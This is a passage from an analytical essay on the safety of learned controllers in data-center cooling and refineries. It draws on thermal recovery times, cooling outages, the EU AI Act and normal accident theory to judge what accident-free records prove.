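| 27 kilowatts | 5.9°C a minute | 1 minute |
| 135 kilowatts | 30°C a minute | 12 seconds |

Lin and colleagues used 4 kilowatts in their example. The 27 kilowatts is the average per rack in a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data-center managers, up from 16 a year earlier. Dladla (2026) reported the survey in *Designing the modern AI cooling stack* on behalf of Schneider Electric, which sells cooling equipment. NVIDIA, which makes the most widely used AI chips, says the largest data centers use over 135 kilowatts a rack, compared with 20 in the past. TechSpot gives 7 to 20 kilowatts for a typical rack, 40 to 60 for high-end racks of graphics processors, and 120 to 140 for NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems. The AFCOM average is above TechSpot's typical range, perhaps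 because a few very dense racks raise it.

The table is only a guide. The densest racks probably weigh more, which slows the heating, but a rack's chips heat up long before its steel frame does.

### Minutes with air, seconds with liquid

When cooling stops in an air-cooled room, the air warms first, and then the servers and walls absorb some of the heat. Lin and colleagues calculated that the air could easily warm by 5°C a minute or more at the start. In one of their simulations, the average temperature rose by about 4°C in the first half-minute but by less than 3°C between the first minute and the fifth. *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from ASHRAE, the American heating and cooling engineers' society, states that air-cooled data centers are usually allowed a minute or more to recover, and often several.

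Most liquid cooling uses cold plates, which are metal blocks on the chips with coolant running through them. A coolant distribution unit pumps the liquid and passes its heat to the building's water. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023), a study for the data-center advisory company Uptime Institute, estimated how long different designs could tolerate their pumps stopping. It gives "seconds" for ordinary cold plates and 30 to 60 seconds for plates in which the coolant boils. Tanks that submerge the servers hold so much liquid that they allow minutes, and often tens of minutes, so liquid cooling doesn't always tighten the coupling.

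At Binghamton University in 2017, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off both coolant pumps on a rack of 14 servers and measured the effect (*Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*). The hottest-running chips, rated at 160 watts, started to throttle at 87°C, slowing down to produce less heat.

| Load on the chip | Time to throttling, coolant at 20°C | Time to throttling, coolant at 45°C |
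|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 25% | 82 seconds | 56 seconds |

With the warmer coolant, a fully loaded chip normally ran at 61°C, so it warmed by 26°C in 23 seconds, or about 68°C a minute. Hotter chips leak more current, which heats them further. The added leakage raised the chip's power by 6 percent before throttling began.

Newer chips may leave even less time. ASHRAE wants tests on chips of up to 1,000 watts. At 1,000 watts, the 23 seconds would shrink to about 4 if nothing else about the chip and its cold plate changed. In its call for research, which closed in December 2025, ASHRAE wrote that nobody had published data on how fast the liquid's temperature can safely rise.

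These times are too short for an operator, or a learned controller that acts every few minutes, to be the main protection. Spare pumps are much more useful. When Alkharabsheh and colleagues switched off one of the two pumps, the flow fell by about a third and the chip temperature rose by less than 1°C. But a power cut is a common-cause failure that stops both pumps at once. Most data centers have batteries that keep the computers running through a power cut, but according to Davis and Bizo, the cooling usually depends on generators, which can take up to a minute to start. Until then, the chips keep producing heat while the coolant stands still. Both studies proposed battery power for the coolant pumps.

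The last protection is throttling, which doesn't depend on the cooling controller. Each chip measures its own temperature and slows down if it gets too hot, much as a safety instrumented system acts on its own sensor. In the Binghamton tests, the chip's temperature leveled off after it throttled. Losing the coolant can still damage chips, but it would usually only slow or stop computing, which is expensive and unlikely to hurt anyone.

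Operators can also reduce the heat by moving computing work elsewhere. Alkharabsheh and colleagues found that removing a chip's load kept it within safe limits without coolant. According to Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*, ASHRAE advises that the move has to finish within the shortest time to throttling. Moving the work in 23 seconds may be difficult.

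Late detection can also lengthen the recovery, so the two delays in the fallback condition are not independent. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, by the engineering consultancy Cundall, describes cases in Sydney where the water returning to the chillers had become so hot that the chillers were hard to restart.

### Energy savings that use up recovery time

A learned controller can't stop a rack from overheating in 23 seconds, but it can affect how much time there is to recover from a cooling failure. Warmer coolant and slower pumps save energy, but both can shorten that time. In the Binghamton tests, a fully loaded chip throttled about a third sooner with coolant at 45°C than at 20°C.

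NVIDIA now promotes coolant at 45°C. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* explains that outdoor coolers can remove heat from liquid that warm for much of the year, with far less need for chillers and almost no water. A site that rarely needs its chillers is also less likely to suffer from a chiller failure. The shorter recovery time matters mainly when the coolant stops flowing.

Jadhav and Liu calculated from a year of records that the pumps on Frontier, a liquid-cooled supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, moved 2.9 times as much water as the machine's temperature limits required. An optimizer might be able to reduce this slack. In their simulation, the best combination of flow and water temperature saved 30.1 percent of the cooling energy.

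Frontier's fixed pump speeds waste energy, but some of the extra flow protects the machine by letting the plant tolerate faults that nobody planned for. If a plant with 2.9 times the necessary flow loses a third of it, about 1.9 times remains. If an optimizer has already cut the flow to 1.2 times what is necessary, losing a third leaves only 0.8 times, and the water gets too hot.

Limiting the speed of changes reduces the saving much less. When Jadhav and Liu restricted how fast the equipment could change, the saving fell only from 30.1 to 27.8 percent. Such limits also protect the pipes. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models six racks that share one coolant distribution unit, and warns that opening a valve too quickly can cause a pressure surge greater than the pipes can withstand. The unit's flow is also limited, so more coolant for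 one rack can mean less for another. A separate unit for each rack would avoid this, but Dladla notes that shared units are cheaper and more efficient at large scale.

A more cautious proposal for Frontier leaves most of the slack in place. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, allowed the water to be at most 1.5°C warmer and each flow at most 10 percent lower than the plant's actual settings. They estimated that these changes could recover up to 96 percent of about 85 megawatt-hours of excess cooling energy a year. Frontier's cooling and other supporting equipment typically draws 0.8 megawatts, or about 7,000 megawatt-hours a year, so the saving would be close to 1 percent of that total. The saving is small partly because they counted only energy above the plant's usual use, and that usual use already includes the generous flow.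 They tested the changes on past records and kept the recorded return temperatures, although less flow would make the water come back warmer.

Most other research on learned control of liquid cooling also relies on simulation. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) is a public test environment built from a model of Frontier, in which learned controllers set cooling towers, pumps and the valves for groups of servers. Researchers can use it to compare methods safely, but not to establish how a controller would behave with real leaks, worn pumps or bad sensors.

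### Two cooling outages

On July 19, 2022, when temperatures in parts of Britain reached 40°C, several redundant cooling systems, some of which should have been able to cover for others, failed at once in a Google data center in London. Google Cloud's official incident report, *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022), lists a disruption of almost 39 hours. According to Behr, Google noticed the problem at about 2:20 p.m. and switched off part of the site at 6 p.m. to prevent damage and a longer outage.

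Engineers had more than three and a half hours to attempt repairs, so the cooling loss was probably partial or gradual. Redundancy helped less than it should have because the hot weather affected all the cooling systems together. ITPro quotes Google as saying that the failures combined with "extraordinarily high outside temperatures". Google did not explain why the systems failed, as Behr and Computing pointed out, so we cannot tell whether this was a system accident in Perrow's sense.

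None of these accounts mentions a learned controller, but this is only weak evidence that none was involved, because Google has not published a list of the data centers its software controls. Cooling failures have continued at Google since then, including one in the Netherlands that disrupted three services for about twelve and a half hours in July 2026 (Google Cloud, 2026).

A cooling failure near Chicago stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest futures exchanges, for about ten hours on November 27 and 28, 2025. CME rents space for its trading systems in a CyrusOne data center. CyrusOne said it had restarted several chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. CME later told customers that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. Neither company reported that a learned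 controller was involved.

On that explanation, the CME outage was a component failure accident, since the operators knew about the danger and had a procedure for it. CME had a backup site but reportedly did not switch to it because it first expected the cooling to return soon. Fallback equipment helps only if someone decides to use it in time, and people tend to wait when a repair seems close.

Both outages were costly, but neither is known to have caused any deaths. They are a useful baseline for judging learned control, because data centers sometimes lose cooling without it. If a site with a learned controller has an outage, investigators will have to find out whether the software caused it, made it worse or was just running at the time.

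### Learned controllers in working data centers

Meta has used a learned controller in one of its data-center regions since 2021 and described the project in a 2024 article on its engineering site. The buildings cool their servers with outside air, and the controller sets how much of that air the fans supply. Meta trained the controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator and reported that it cut the fans' energy use by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent on average.

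Zhan and colleagues (2025) used offline reinforcement learning in a large commercial data center. In this method, the program learns a policy from existing operating records without making trial moves of its own. Such records usually cover few combinations of settings, as the developers of BCOOLER found. Zhan and colleagues therefore built some physics into the neural network that models the server room, including the links between the room's parts. The finished policy directly controlled the room's air-cooling units.

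Jadhav and Liu cite savings of 14 to 21 percent for that deployment. Zhan and colleagues ran about 2,000 hours of experiments and reported no violations of the temperature and other operating limits. By the same calculation as for the column at Yokkaichi, that record is compatible with an average of one violation about every four weeks. It is still unusually good evidence, because most researchers never test their controls outside simulation. Of 28 control studies that *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* classified from their abstracts, 18 used only simulation and 5 reached physical equipment or a working data center.

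Both projects used air cooling, where there are usually minutes to correct a mistake. Their results therefore provide little evidence about liquid-cooled racks, even if the algorithm is the same.

Another safeguard is to test each action on a simulated copy of the plant, often called a digital twin, before the real equipment carries it out. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Alibaba, presents such a system. Several learned policies propose settings, and the software tests each one in the twin. If a proposal would break a limit, the software replaces it with the nearest safe setting. An expert can then approve the chosen action, change it or fall back to a cautious policy.

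The copy was accurate in normal operation, with average errors of 0.5 to 2.9 percent. In tests, the best policy saved 4.09 percent of the energy and always kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C. But Zhang and colleagues trained the policies and measured these results in the copy, not in the real data center. An error in the copy could therefore produce a bad policy, cause its actions to be approved and make its results look good, which would be a common-cause failure. A check against readings from the real plant, or at least against a separately built model, would be more convincing.

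Expert review is also too slow for an emergency response on a rack with 23 seconds to recover, though it suits slower decisions, such as setting the water temperature for the next hour.

Operators now trust AI less with such decisions. Zhang and colleagues cite Uptime Institute surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make decisions in data centers fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024. They attribute the decline largely to greater awareness that AI can add new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to understand. No known disaster involving a learned cooling controller explains the change. Publicity about chatbots' mistakes may have contributed, although chatbots and cooling controllers fail in different ways.

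Distrust may also limit learned control to sites with plenty of spare cooling, which would make it look safer than it is. The choice of non-critical equipment may have had the same effect in Japan.

### NVIDIA's automated leak response

Liquid cooling can leak water inside a server, a danger that air cooling doesn't have. Davis and Bizo estimated that such a leak would affect the computer with effectively no delay, and that a repair would probably require shutting down every server on the same coolant loop.

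In November 2026 NVIDIA (2026) described how its Mission Control software responds to leaks. Sensors in and around the racks detect the liquid. The software can then stop the computing work and isolate the affected servers, while the building management system controls the power circuits and cooling valves. Operators choose the response in advance and can vary it by the leak's location and the number of devices affected, with templates for anything from a single device to a whole building.

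The automated response to a leak follows configured policies and does not need a learned controller. Fixed rules are a good choice because a leak calls for a few known actions, and staff can test the rules before an emergency. Automation also removes most of the delay of a phone call between the people who run the computers and those who run the building.

The connection makes faults more likely to spread through the control software between the building's cooling system and the computers. With air cooling, the building's staff supplied cold air and the computer staff looked after everything inside the rack, so a fault on one side was less likely to affect the other. Now a faulty leak sensor or a badly written policy could stop healthy servers and close valves that other racks need. Risking an unnecessary shutdown of one rack is reasonable to avoid water damage, but shutting down a whole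 room should require more evidence, such as readings from two independent sensors.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI that its provider intends as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Such infrastructure can include cloud and data-center services, but a machine-learning cooling controller does not automatically count as a safety component.

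The Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center. A controller that only chooses efficient water temperatures seems to fall outside this description, because its purpose is to save energy. Learned software that detects overheating and shuts servers down would be much more likely to fit.

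The Act's general definition of a safety component also includes a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property, so the boundary is less clear than it seems from those examples. A company could argue that its controller falls outside this definition because independent safeguards would protect the servers if it failed. That argument is strong for an air-cooled room with tested backup controls, but weaker for dense racks where a bad flow setting could damage expensive chips before the backup takes effect.

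The Act does not count software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. The Act would therefore not cover a leak response made up entirely of such rules, even though that response protects equipment more directly than most learned controllers do.

Providers of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, check its training data, keep automatic logs, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. They must also make it robust against faults, and the Act suggests backup or fail-safe plans for this. Logs of every override and fallback would be especially valuable, but the Act does not require providers to publish them.

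Under the original law, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027, at the latest. The law exempts most high-risk systems already in service on the starting date, unless their design later changes significantly. Retraining a cooling controller every day may not count as a change in design. Moving the controller from air-cooled rooms to liquid-cooled racks would be a stronger case for a new assessment, because it could reduce the time for fallback from minutes to seconds.

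## What the safeguards and the record show about Perrow's theory

Perrow placed whole industries on his chart, but two units in the same refinery can differ greatly in complexity and coupling. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes a footnote in which he conceded that he might have inferred a system's complexity and coupling partly from how often it had accidents. If he did, the chart is not evidence that those properties cause accidents.

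Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues recommended judging each system by its actual design. Engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system, though looser coupling usually makes it less efficient. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow himself gave the example of Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors, which are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient.

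### Where each deployment belongs on the chart

As Leveson advises, the placements in the table do not take the accident record into account. They are judgments based on published descriptions of the equipment, and the companies have not published recovery times for the process units. The last column shows the learned controller's effect separately from the properties of the plant.

| Deployment | Plant's interactions | Plant's coupling | What the learned controller changes |
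|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centers (air cooling) | Moderately complex | Moderate: minutes to recover | One program sets many machines, within a narrow range |
| BCOOLER's two sites | Moderately complex | Loose: buildings warm slowly | Uses up accidental margins |
| Yokkaichi column | Complex: depends on other units' waste heat | Fairly loose: people adjusted it every 15 minutes | Makes the column rely more on waste heat |
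| Kawasaki crude unit | Complex | Probably tight | Connects 930 sensors to 13 valves |
| Fadhili gas unit | Complex: liquid circulates between columns | Probably tight | Adds agents that depend on one another |
| Big West debutanizer | Complex: limits another unit | Tight: runs close to flooding | Steadies the column, but allows higher throughput |
| Liquid-cooled racks | Moderately complex | Very tight: often seconds to recover | Little known use outside simulation |

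Data-center cooling is the hardest system to place on Perrow's chart. Its chillers, towers and pumps all affect one another, which adds complexity. But one chiller can often substitute for another, thousands of sensors give fairly direct information, and engineers understand the physics of air and water well. It therefore belongs near the middle of Perrow's scale from linear to complex interactions. Denser racks tighten its coupling much more than they increase its complexity.

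Learned controllers generally make a plant more complex, because one program connects many readings to many machines. They loosen the plant's coupling if steadier operation leaves more slack, but tighten it if the company moves its targets closer to a limit, as Big West did with its diesel.

These placements are rough partly because Perrow never explained how to measure either property. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, called the theory's concepts ill-defined, and attempts to measure them support his criticism. John Sammarco, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, proposed measures for computer systems in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*. An analyst draws a graph of which variables depend on which others, then counts its features. One of the 15 measures he tried, cyclomatic complexity, is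 the number of independent paths through the graph:

V = e − n + 2

Here *e* is the number of connections and *n* the number of points. A simple control loop with one sensor and one valve scores 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, so 13 separate loops score 13. The result for Kawasaki's learned controller depends on how the analyst draws it. With a line from every sensor to every valve, the score is

12,090 − 943 + 2 = 11,149

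If the analyst draws the software as a single box between the sensors and the valves, the score is

943 − 944 + 2 = 1

Depending on how it is drawn, the same software is either more than 850 times as complex as the 13 loops or much simpler than all of them together. The single box would suit an engineer who wants to know how many programs to maintain. Perrow asked how a fault can spread, and the drawing that shows the software's connections is more useful for answering that, although many of those connections probably have little effect.

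Sammarco also tested whether complexity confuses people by having 32 volunteers operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting system. They found the complex version less predictable and harder to observe and use. This supports Perrow's account of why operators struggle, but a lighting simulation cannot show whether complexity causes accidents.

### Wolf's test on refineries

Frederick Wolf looked for that link in real plants. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he noted that researchers had rarely tested Perrow's theory since 1984. His measure of complexity starts from the points in a refinery where people or instruments monitor and control flow, pressure, temperature and similar quantities. Wolf counted the possible states of each quantity at each point and multiplied the counts together:

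C = Q₁ × Q₂ × Q₃ × …

The product *C* is the largest number of states the refinery could be in. If ten points each have three quantities that can be low, normal or high, *C* is 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion. Wolf classed continuous processes as more tightly coupled than batch processes, which allow more flexibility in timing and sequence.

In a 2000 doctoral dissertation, Wolf applied these measures to 36 refineries that operated between 1992 and 1997. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. Perrow thought that an earlier paper by Wolf and a colleague had measured both properties effectively and supported his theory.

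Wolf's finding that complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidents only partly supports Perrow's theory. A larger refinery has more control points, so it scores higher on Wolf's index, but it also has more pipes and pumps that can leak on their own. Unless the analysis separates complexity from size, either could explain the additional accidents. Wolf also counted a release from a corroded pipe the same as one from an unforeseen interaction, so the finding doesn't show that the additional accidents were system accidents.

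His index would also give a refinery the same score before and after it installed a learned controller, because new software adds no pipes and need not add any control points. A better test would compare refineries with similar scores, some with learned control and some without.

In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) later studied 70 US refineries over 1993–1997 and reported a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases. He suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process. An optimizer can tighten coupling in the same way as a tight budget, by removing spare flow or temperature margin whose only visible effect was a higher energy bill.

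But *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a study of 70 US refineries over the same years, found no significant relationship between releases and capital spending on health, environment and safety. This is consistent with Perrow's doubts about adding equipment. However, refineries with the worst problems may spend the most on fixing them, which would hide any benefit.

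### Can the safeguards take the credit?

The table lists the main safeguards by the problem that each mainly reduces.

| Safeguard | Problem it mainly reduces | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow operating range | Interaction: keeps the plant in familiar conditions | The company widens the range after good results |
| Review of repairs, retraining and other changes | Interaction: looks for unexpected effects in advance | Nobody realizes that a repair affects the software |
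| Limits on predicted readings | Interaction: rejects harmful combinations of settings | A wrong model or sensor |
| Limits on the speed of changes | Coupling: gives people time to notice a mistake | Many small steps in the wrong direction |
| Spare flow, cooling or storage | Coupling: lengthens the recovery time | Managers or an optimizer cut it to save money |
| Fallback to conventional control | Harm after the learned controller fails | A shared sensor, or too little time |
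| Operator override | Harm after the learned controller fails | Lost skill, or reluctance to step in |
| Separate shutdown system | Harm after control fails | Missed tests, or parts shared with the controller |
| Relief valves and chip throttling | Harm after other protection fails | Relief into an unsafe place, or heat that rises too fast |

The best argument for crediting the safeguards is that some of them work however bad the software is. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. A separate shutdown system is similar. Suppose a learned controller made a dangerous mistake every year and no operator ever caught one. If an independent trip fails 1 time in 100 and the relief system also fails 1 time in 100, layer-of-protection analysis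 gives

1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or one disaster in 10,000 years. So even a poor controller could run for decades without a disaster.

That calculation shows why a disaster would be unlikely, but not whether the safeguards have prevented one. They would have done so only if they had stopped dangerous mistakes by learned controllers. The building managers' equipment sometimes rejected BCOOLER, but the other companies have published almost nothing about how often their safeguards acted. Without that information, the public record would look the same whether a controller made no dangerous mistakes or the safeguards stopped them all.

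The first three safeguards in the table mainly reduce interaction. The others give people more time or limit the damage, but they leave the plant as complex as before. Even if they prevented every disaster, small failures could still combine in the unexpected ways that Perrow described.

### Reliable organizations

People and organizations may deserve more credit for safety than equipment does. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers challenged Perrow's pessimism by studying what they called high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which did dangerous work with few accidents. These organizations had deep technical knowledge, gave safety high priority, paid attention to small problems and learned from them. In a crisis, they let people close to the work make decisions.

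Some teams that deployed learned control had similar habits. At Yokkaichi, operators checked the software's advice for six months, and BCOOLER's developers watched their system closely enough to find faults that automatic checks had missed. But new projects usually get more attention than routine ones, so these habits may not last.

The research also has a selection problem. Leveson and colleagues argued that studying only organizations with good records cannot show that their practices caused those records. Evidence on learned control has the same problem, because companies have more reason to announce a successful project than an abandoned one.

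Leveson and her colleagues also doubted that the organizations La Porte studied were as complex or tightly coupled as he thought. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors, so one mistake has limited effects. The organizations also understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. Learned controllers lack that stability. BCOOLER retrained its neural networks every day, and its developers could not fully predict what the networks had learned.

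One practice that does transfer well comes from aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this is safe because the sailor can only decide to abort, which normally puts the aircraft in a safer state. At a busy airport, however, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft.

BCOOLER's off switch was safe because the conventional system was ready to run the plant. But stopping the software at Yokkaichi meant adjusting the valves by hand, and switching off one agent at Fadhili might upset the work of another. A company has to make sure that stopping a controller is safe before it gives every operator the power to do so.

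Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. A controller that acts every five minutes would pass this test in 70 days if each of its 20,000 decisions counted as a chance to fail, but most of them could not have caused a catastrophe and should not count. Dulac and colleagues objected to the test itself, because an organization that could fail at any second could have an accident every day and still pass. They recommended comparing accident rates for the same activity over the same operating time.

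### When safeguards backfire

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, studied near misses in America's handling of nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's theory explained them better than high-reliability theory did. Leveson and colleagues replied that the same near misses could also show how well the defenses worked.

Sagan later applied his argument to nuclear guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he argued that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, summarizes the three ways this could happen.

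The first is a common-mode error, in which an added part causes everything to fail. For guards, this could be a recruit who secretly works for terrorists. Sagan's engineering example was an aircraft, where each extra engine is a backup but could also start a fire. In the invented figures below, any one engine can keep the aircraft flying. Each engine stops on 1 flight in 100, independently of the others, and starts a disastrous fire on 1 flight in 100,000.

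| Engines | All engines stop, per 100,000 flights | Disastrous fires, per 100,000 flights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 4 | 4.0 |

The second and third engines help a great deal, but the fourth makes the aircraft more dangerous. The same could be true of automatic checks that can take over a plant, since each one might take over by mistake at a bad moment.

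The second problem is shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect someone else to catch mistakes. The Yokkaichi staff's confidence in their plant's safety instruments could lead an operator to shirk in this way and react more slowly.

The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risk because they feel protected. Leveson and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers approved a cold-weather launch partly because a second rubber seal backed up the first. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second. Google's plan to widen its software's operating range after good results could become a mild case of overcompensation, although a gradual, well-tested expansion would be sensible.

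In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed with Sagan that guards should not be treated as independent spare parts, and said the same of people in any safety-critical job. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Yellman thought Sagan overemphasized the dangers of redundancy, while Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy at all, because one guard may not be able to do the job alone.

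Ghaffarzadegan then simulated a security force that hired more guards whenever security fell short. Common-mode errors made the policy backfire, and shirking made matters worse. Overcompensation did not make the policy backfire by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to common-mode errors. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is internally consistent, but it is weak evidence about real organizations because Ghaffarzadegan built the model mostly from Sagan's assumptions.

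For learned control, the objection is strongest against safeguards that share the controller's sensors, computer or staff. It is much weaker against a simple relief valve. It is also weaker against the measures Leveson considers most effective, such as using less dangerous material or simplifying the design, because these add no parts.

### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson also questioned the idea that accidents start with failures. In her account, an accident happens when a system does not adequately enforce the constraints that keep it safe. Her *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* contrasts this approach with the traditional view of an accident as a chain of failures.

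The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, is one of her examples. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the movement produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs, the software and the engines all did what their designers had specified, but nobody had made sure that the engines would keep running until the spacecraft was on the ground.

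This idea fits learned controllers well. At the BCOOLER site with mismatched temperature sensors, the water could become too warm after a technician correctly repaired one sensor and the software kept using a setpoint that had worked for months. To prevent this, the plant would need a rule that someone checks the controller after every recalibration, and a person with the authority to enforce it. Replacing parts more often would not help. Leveson's term "constraint" therefore covers such rules and authority as well as the limits in a controller's software.

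Her approach also offers a reason to be less fatalistic than Perrow. Dulac and colleagues argued that he considered only redundancy as an engineering solution, although simpler and more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. That criticism is partly unfair, because Perrow recommended such redesigns himself. He and his critics disagree about whether companies will accept the lost efficiency. Owners of learned controllers usually bought them for efficiency, so they may be especially reluctant to give it up.

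### Slow tasks with limited harm

A different explanation is that companies gave learned controllers tasks in which even a serious mistake could not cause a disaster. Perrow's theory would then have nothing to explain, because he treated catastrophic potential separately from complexity and coupling.

This accounts well for cooling. If Google's software and every safeguard around it had failed badly, the servers would have slowed down or stopped. A similar failure of BCOOLER would have made the buildings it cooled uncomfortable. The absence of mass deaths at such sites is therefore not evidence that the software is safe enough for a chemical plant. Leveson and colleagues criticized Perrow for comparing the risks of systems with different hazards, and counting data centers and refineries in the same safety record would repeat that mistake.

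Yokkaichi partly fits the explanation, because its valves need only slow adjustments but the butadiene in the column is flammable. The Japanese plant owner who said companies would first use AI on non-critical equipment was describing a deliberate policy. If the policy worked, it should count as a safeguard, because keeping an unproven controller away from serious hazards is more reliable than giving it a dangerous job and then adding several checks.

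The explanation is less convincing for the newer installations, where the tasks are difficult and can be dangerous. Kawasaki's controller handles changes of crude oil, Fadhili's unit removes toxic hydrogen sulfide, and Big West's debutanizer runs close to flooding. But the companies do not report that the software handles startups or emergencies, so it may still not have been used during the most dangerous periods.

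Hopkins's main criticism of Perrow's theory is that it applies to only a very small category of accidents and has little relevance to policy. The cases in which plants lost control before 2010 mostly support him on the first point. Flixborough, Bhopal and Texas City killed many people without being system accidents. A company that installs a learned controller should therefore worry first about ordinary problems, such as a broken sensor that managers know about and do not repair.

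Perrow's claim about policy is harder to accept. His two properties remain useful for finding hazards even if few accidents fit his definition. For example, asking how many valves depend on one sensor, or how long a rack can go without coolant, leads directly to practical changes.

### What accident reports would reveal

Learned control has caused no publicly known disaster, but this conclusion is based on companies' accounts and reports about particular accidents, not on a systematic search of accident databases. The companies do not attribute any injury, toxic release or major outage to the software in their accounts of Google's data centers, the BCOOLER trials, Yokkaichi, Kawasaki, Fadhili and Big West, and neither do the operators in their accounts of the cooling failures in London and near Chicago.

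A proper search would cover investigation boards, national regulators and operators' outage reports. It would also have to establish whether learned software was running during each incident, which the report may not mention. CSB's *Incident Reports Volume 4* (2026) describes an explosion in an industrial stove whose steel dome had corroded from an inch thick to about a tenth of an inch beside a badly welded repair. Investigators can measure thin steel after an explosion, but they would need logs of the software's readings, predictions and commands to find out whether it contributed by choosing a bad setpoint.

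Even good accident reports don't show how often the same conditions occur without an accident. Perrow wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that investigators who find two conditions at an accident tend to blame the accident on them, but nobody investigates the plants that had both conditions and no accident. If a learned controller were running during an accident, investigators would need to know how often similar controllers had run safely under the same conditions.

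### How much a clean record proves

The calculation used for the Yokkaichi column applies to any record without accidents. After *n* controller-years without one, the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate is about

3 / n

| Controller-years without an accident | Upper bound on the accident rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 a year |
| 11 | 0.27 a year |
| 300 | 0.01 a year |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 a year |

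The controller at Yokkaichi has run for roughly four years. Kawasaki's two units bring the total to about 11 controller-years, if both have run without a break since their launches and had no unreported accident. That record is still consistent with a rate as high as one accident per controller every three or four years. To show from experience alone that the rate is no more than 1 in 10,000 a year, companies would need 30,000 accident-free controller-years, such as 1,000 controllers running for 30 years. They don't wait for that much evidence before using conventional equipment either. Engineers combine shorter records with tests of each part and an analysis of how the parts might fail together.

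The upper bound does not mean that accidents are likely to be that frequent. The more useful question is whether the clean record can distinguish a safe technology from a dangerous one. The 17 American releases in 20 years that had Bhopal's catastrophic potential work out to 0.85 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 American plants were capable of such a release. The average rate was then about 0.0028 per plant each year, and the chance of none in 11 plant-years was

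e^(−0.0028 × 11) ≈ 97 percent

If learned control made such releases ten times as frequent, the chance of none would still be about 73 percent. Eleven years without one are therefore likely whether learned control leaves the danger unchanged or makes it ten times worse. This is the best argument that the record is too short, and it applies equally to using the record against Perrow, whose theory does not predict a disaster in so little operating time.

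The column's record is good evidence against frequent failures but provides little evidence about rare ones. If the Yokkaichi software had caused an accident twice a year on average, the chance of four years without one would be about 1 in 3,000.

### Why adding up plants is misleading

Pooling the records of many plants increases *n*, but the 3/*n* bound then applies only to their average rate. Suppose a company has 100 controller-years without an accident, 95 from air-cooled rooms and 5 from liquid-cooled racks. The pooled bound is 0.03 a year. For the liquid-cooled racks alone, it is

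3 / 5 = 0.6 a year

which is 20 times as high.

A hundred sites running the same model do not provide 100 independent tests of it. All of them may run well until a rare kind of weather or a faulty update exposes the same flaw at every site. Sites with separately developed models would be less likely to fail together. Retraining also makes the older part of a record weaker evidence of safety, because a new version may behave differently in conditions that the old one handled safely.

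Unreported overrides could make the record even less informative. If operators switch a controller off for 10 percent of the time, four calendar years contain only 3.6 years of learned control, which raises the bound slightly, from 0.75 to 0.83 a year. But if they always switch it off in heat waves, the record contains no data on how it performs in them, however many years it covers.

Counts of overrides and fallbacks would also allow a much better estimate of the danger. Suppose that conventional control took over from the learned controller 20 times in four years, each time because of a dangerous condition. If the fallback fails 1 time in 10 and an independent trip fails 1 time in 100, the expected accident rate is

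5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year

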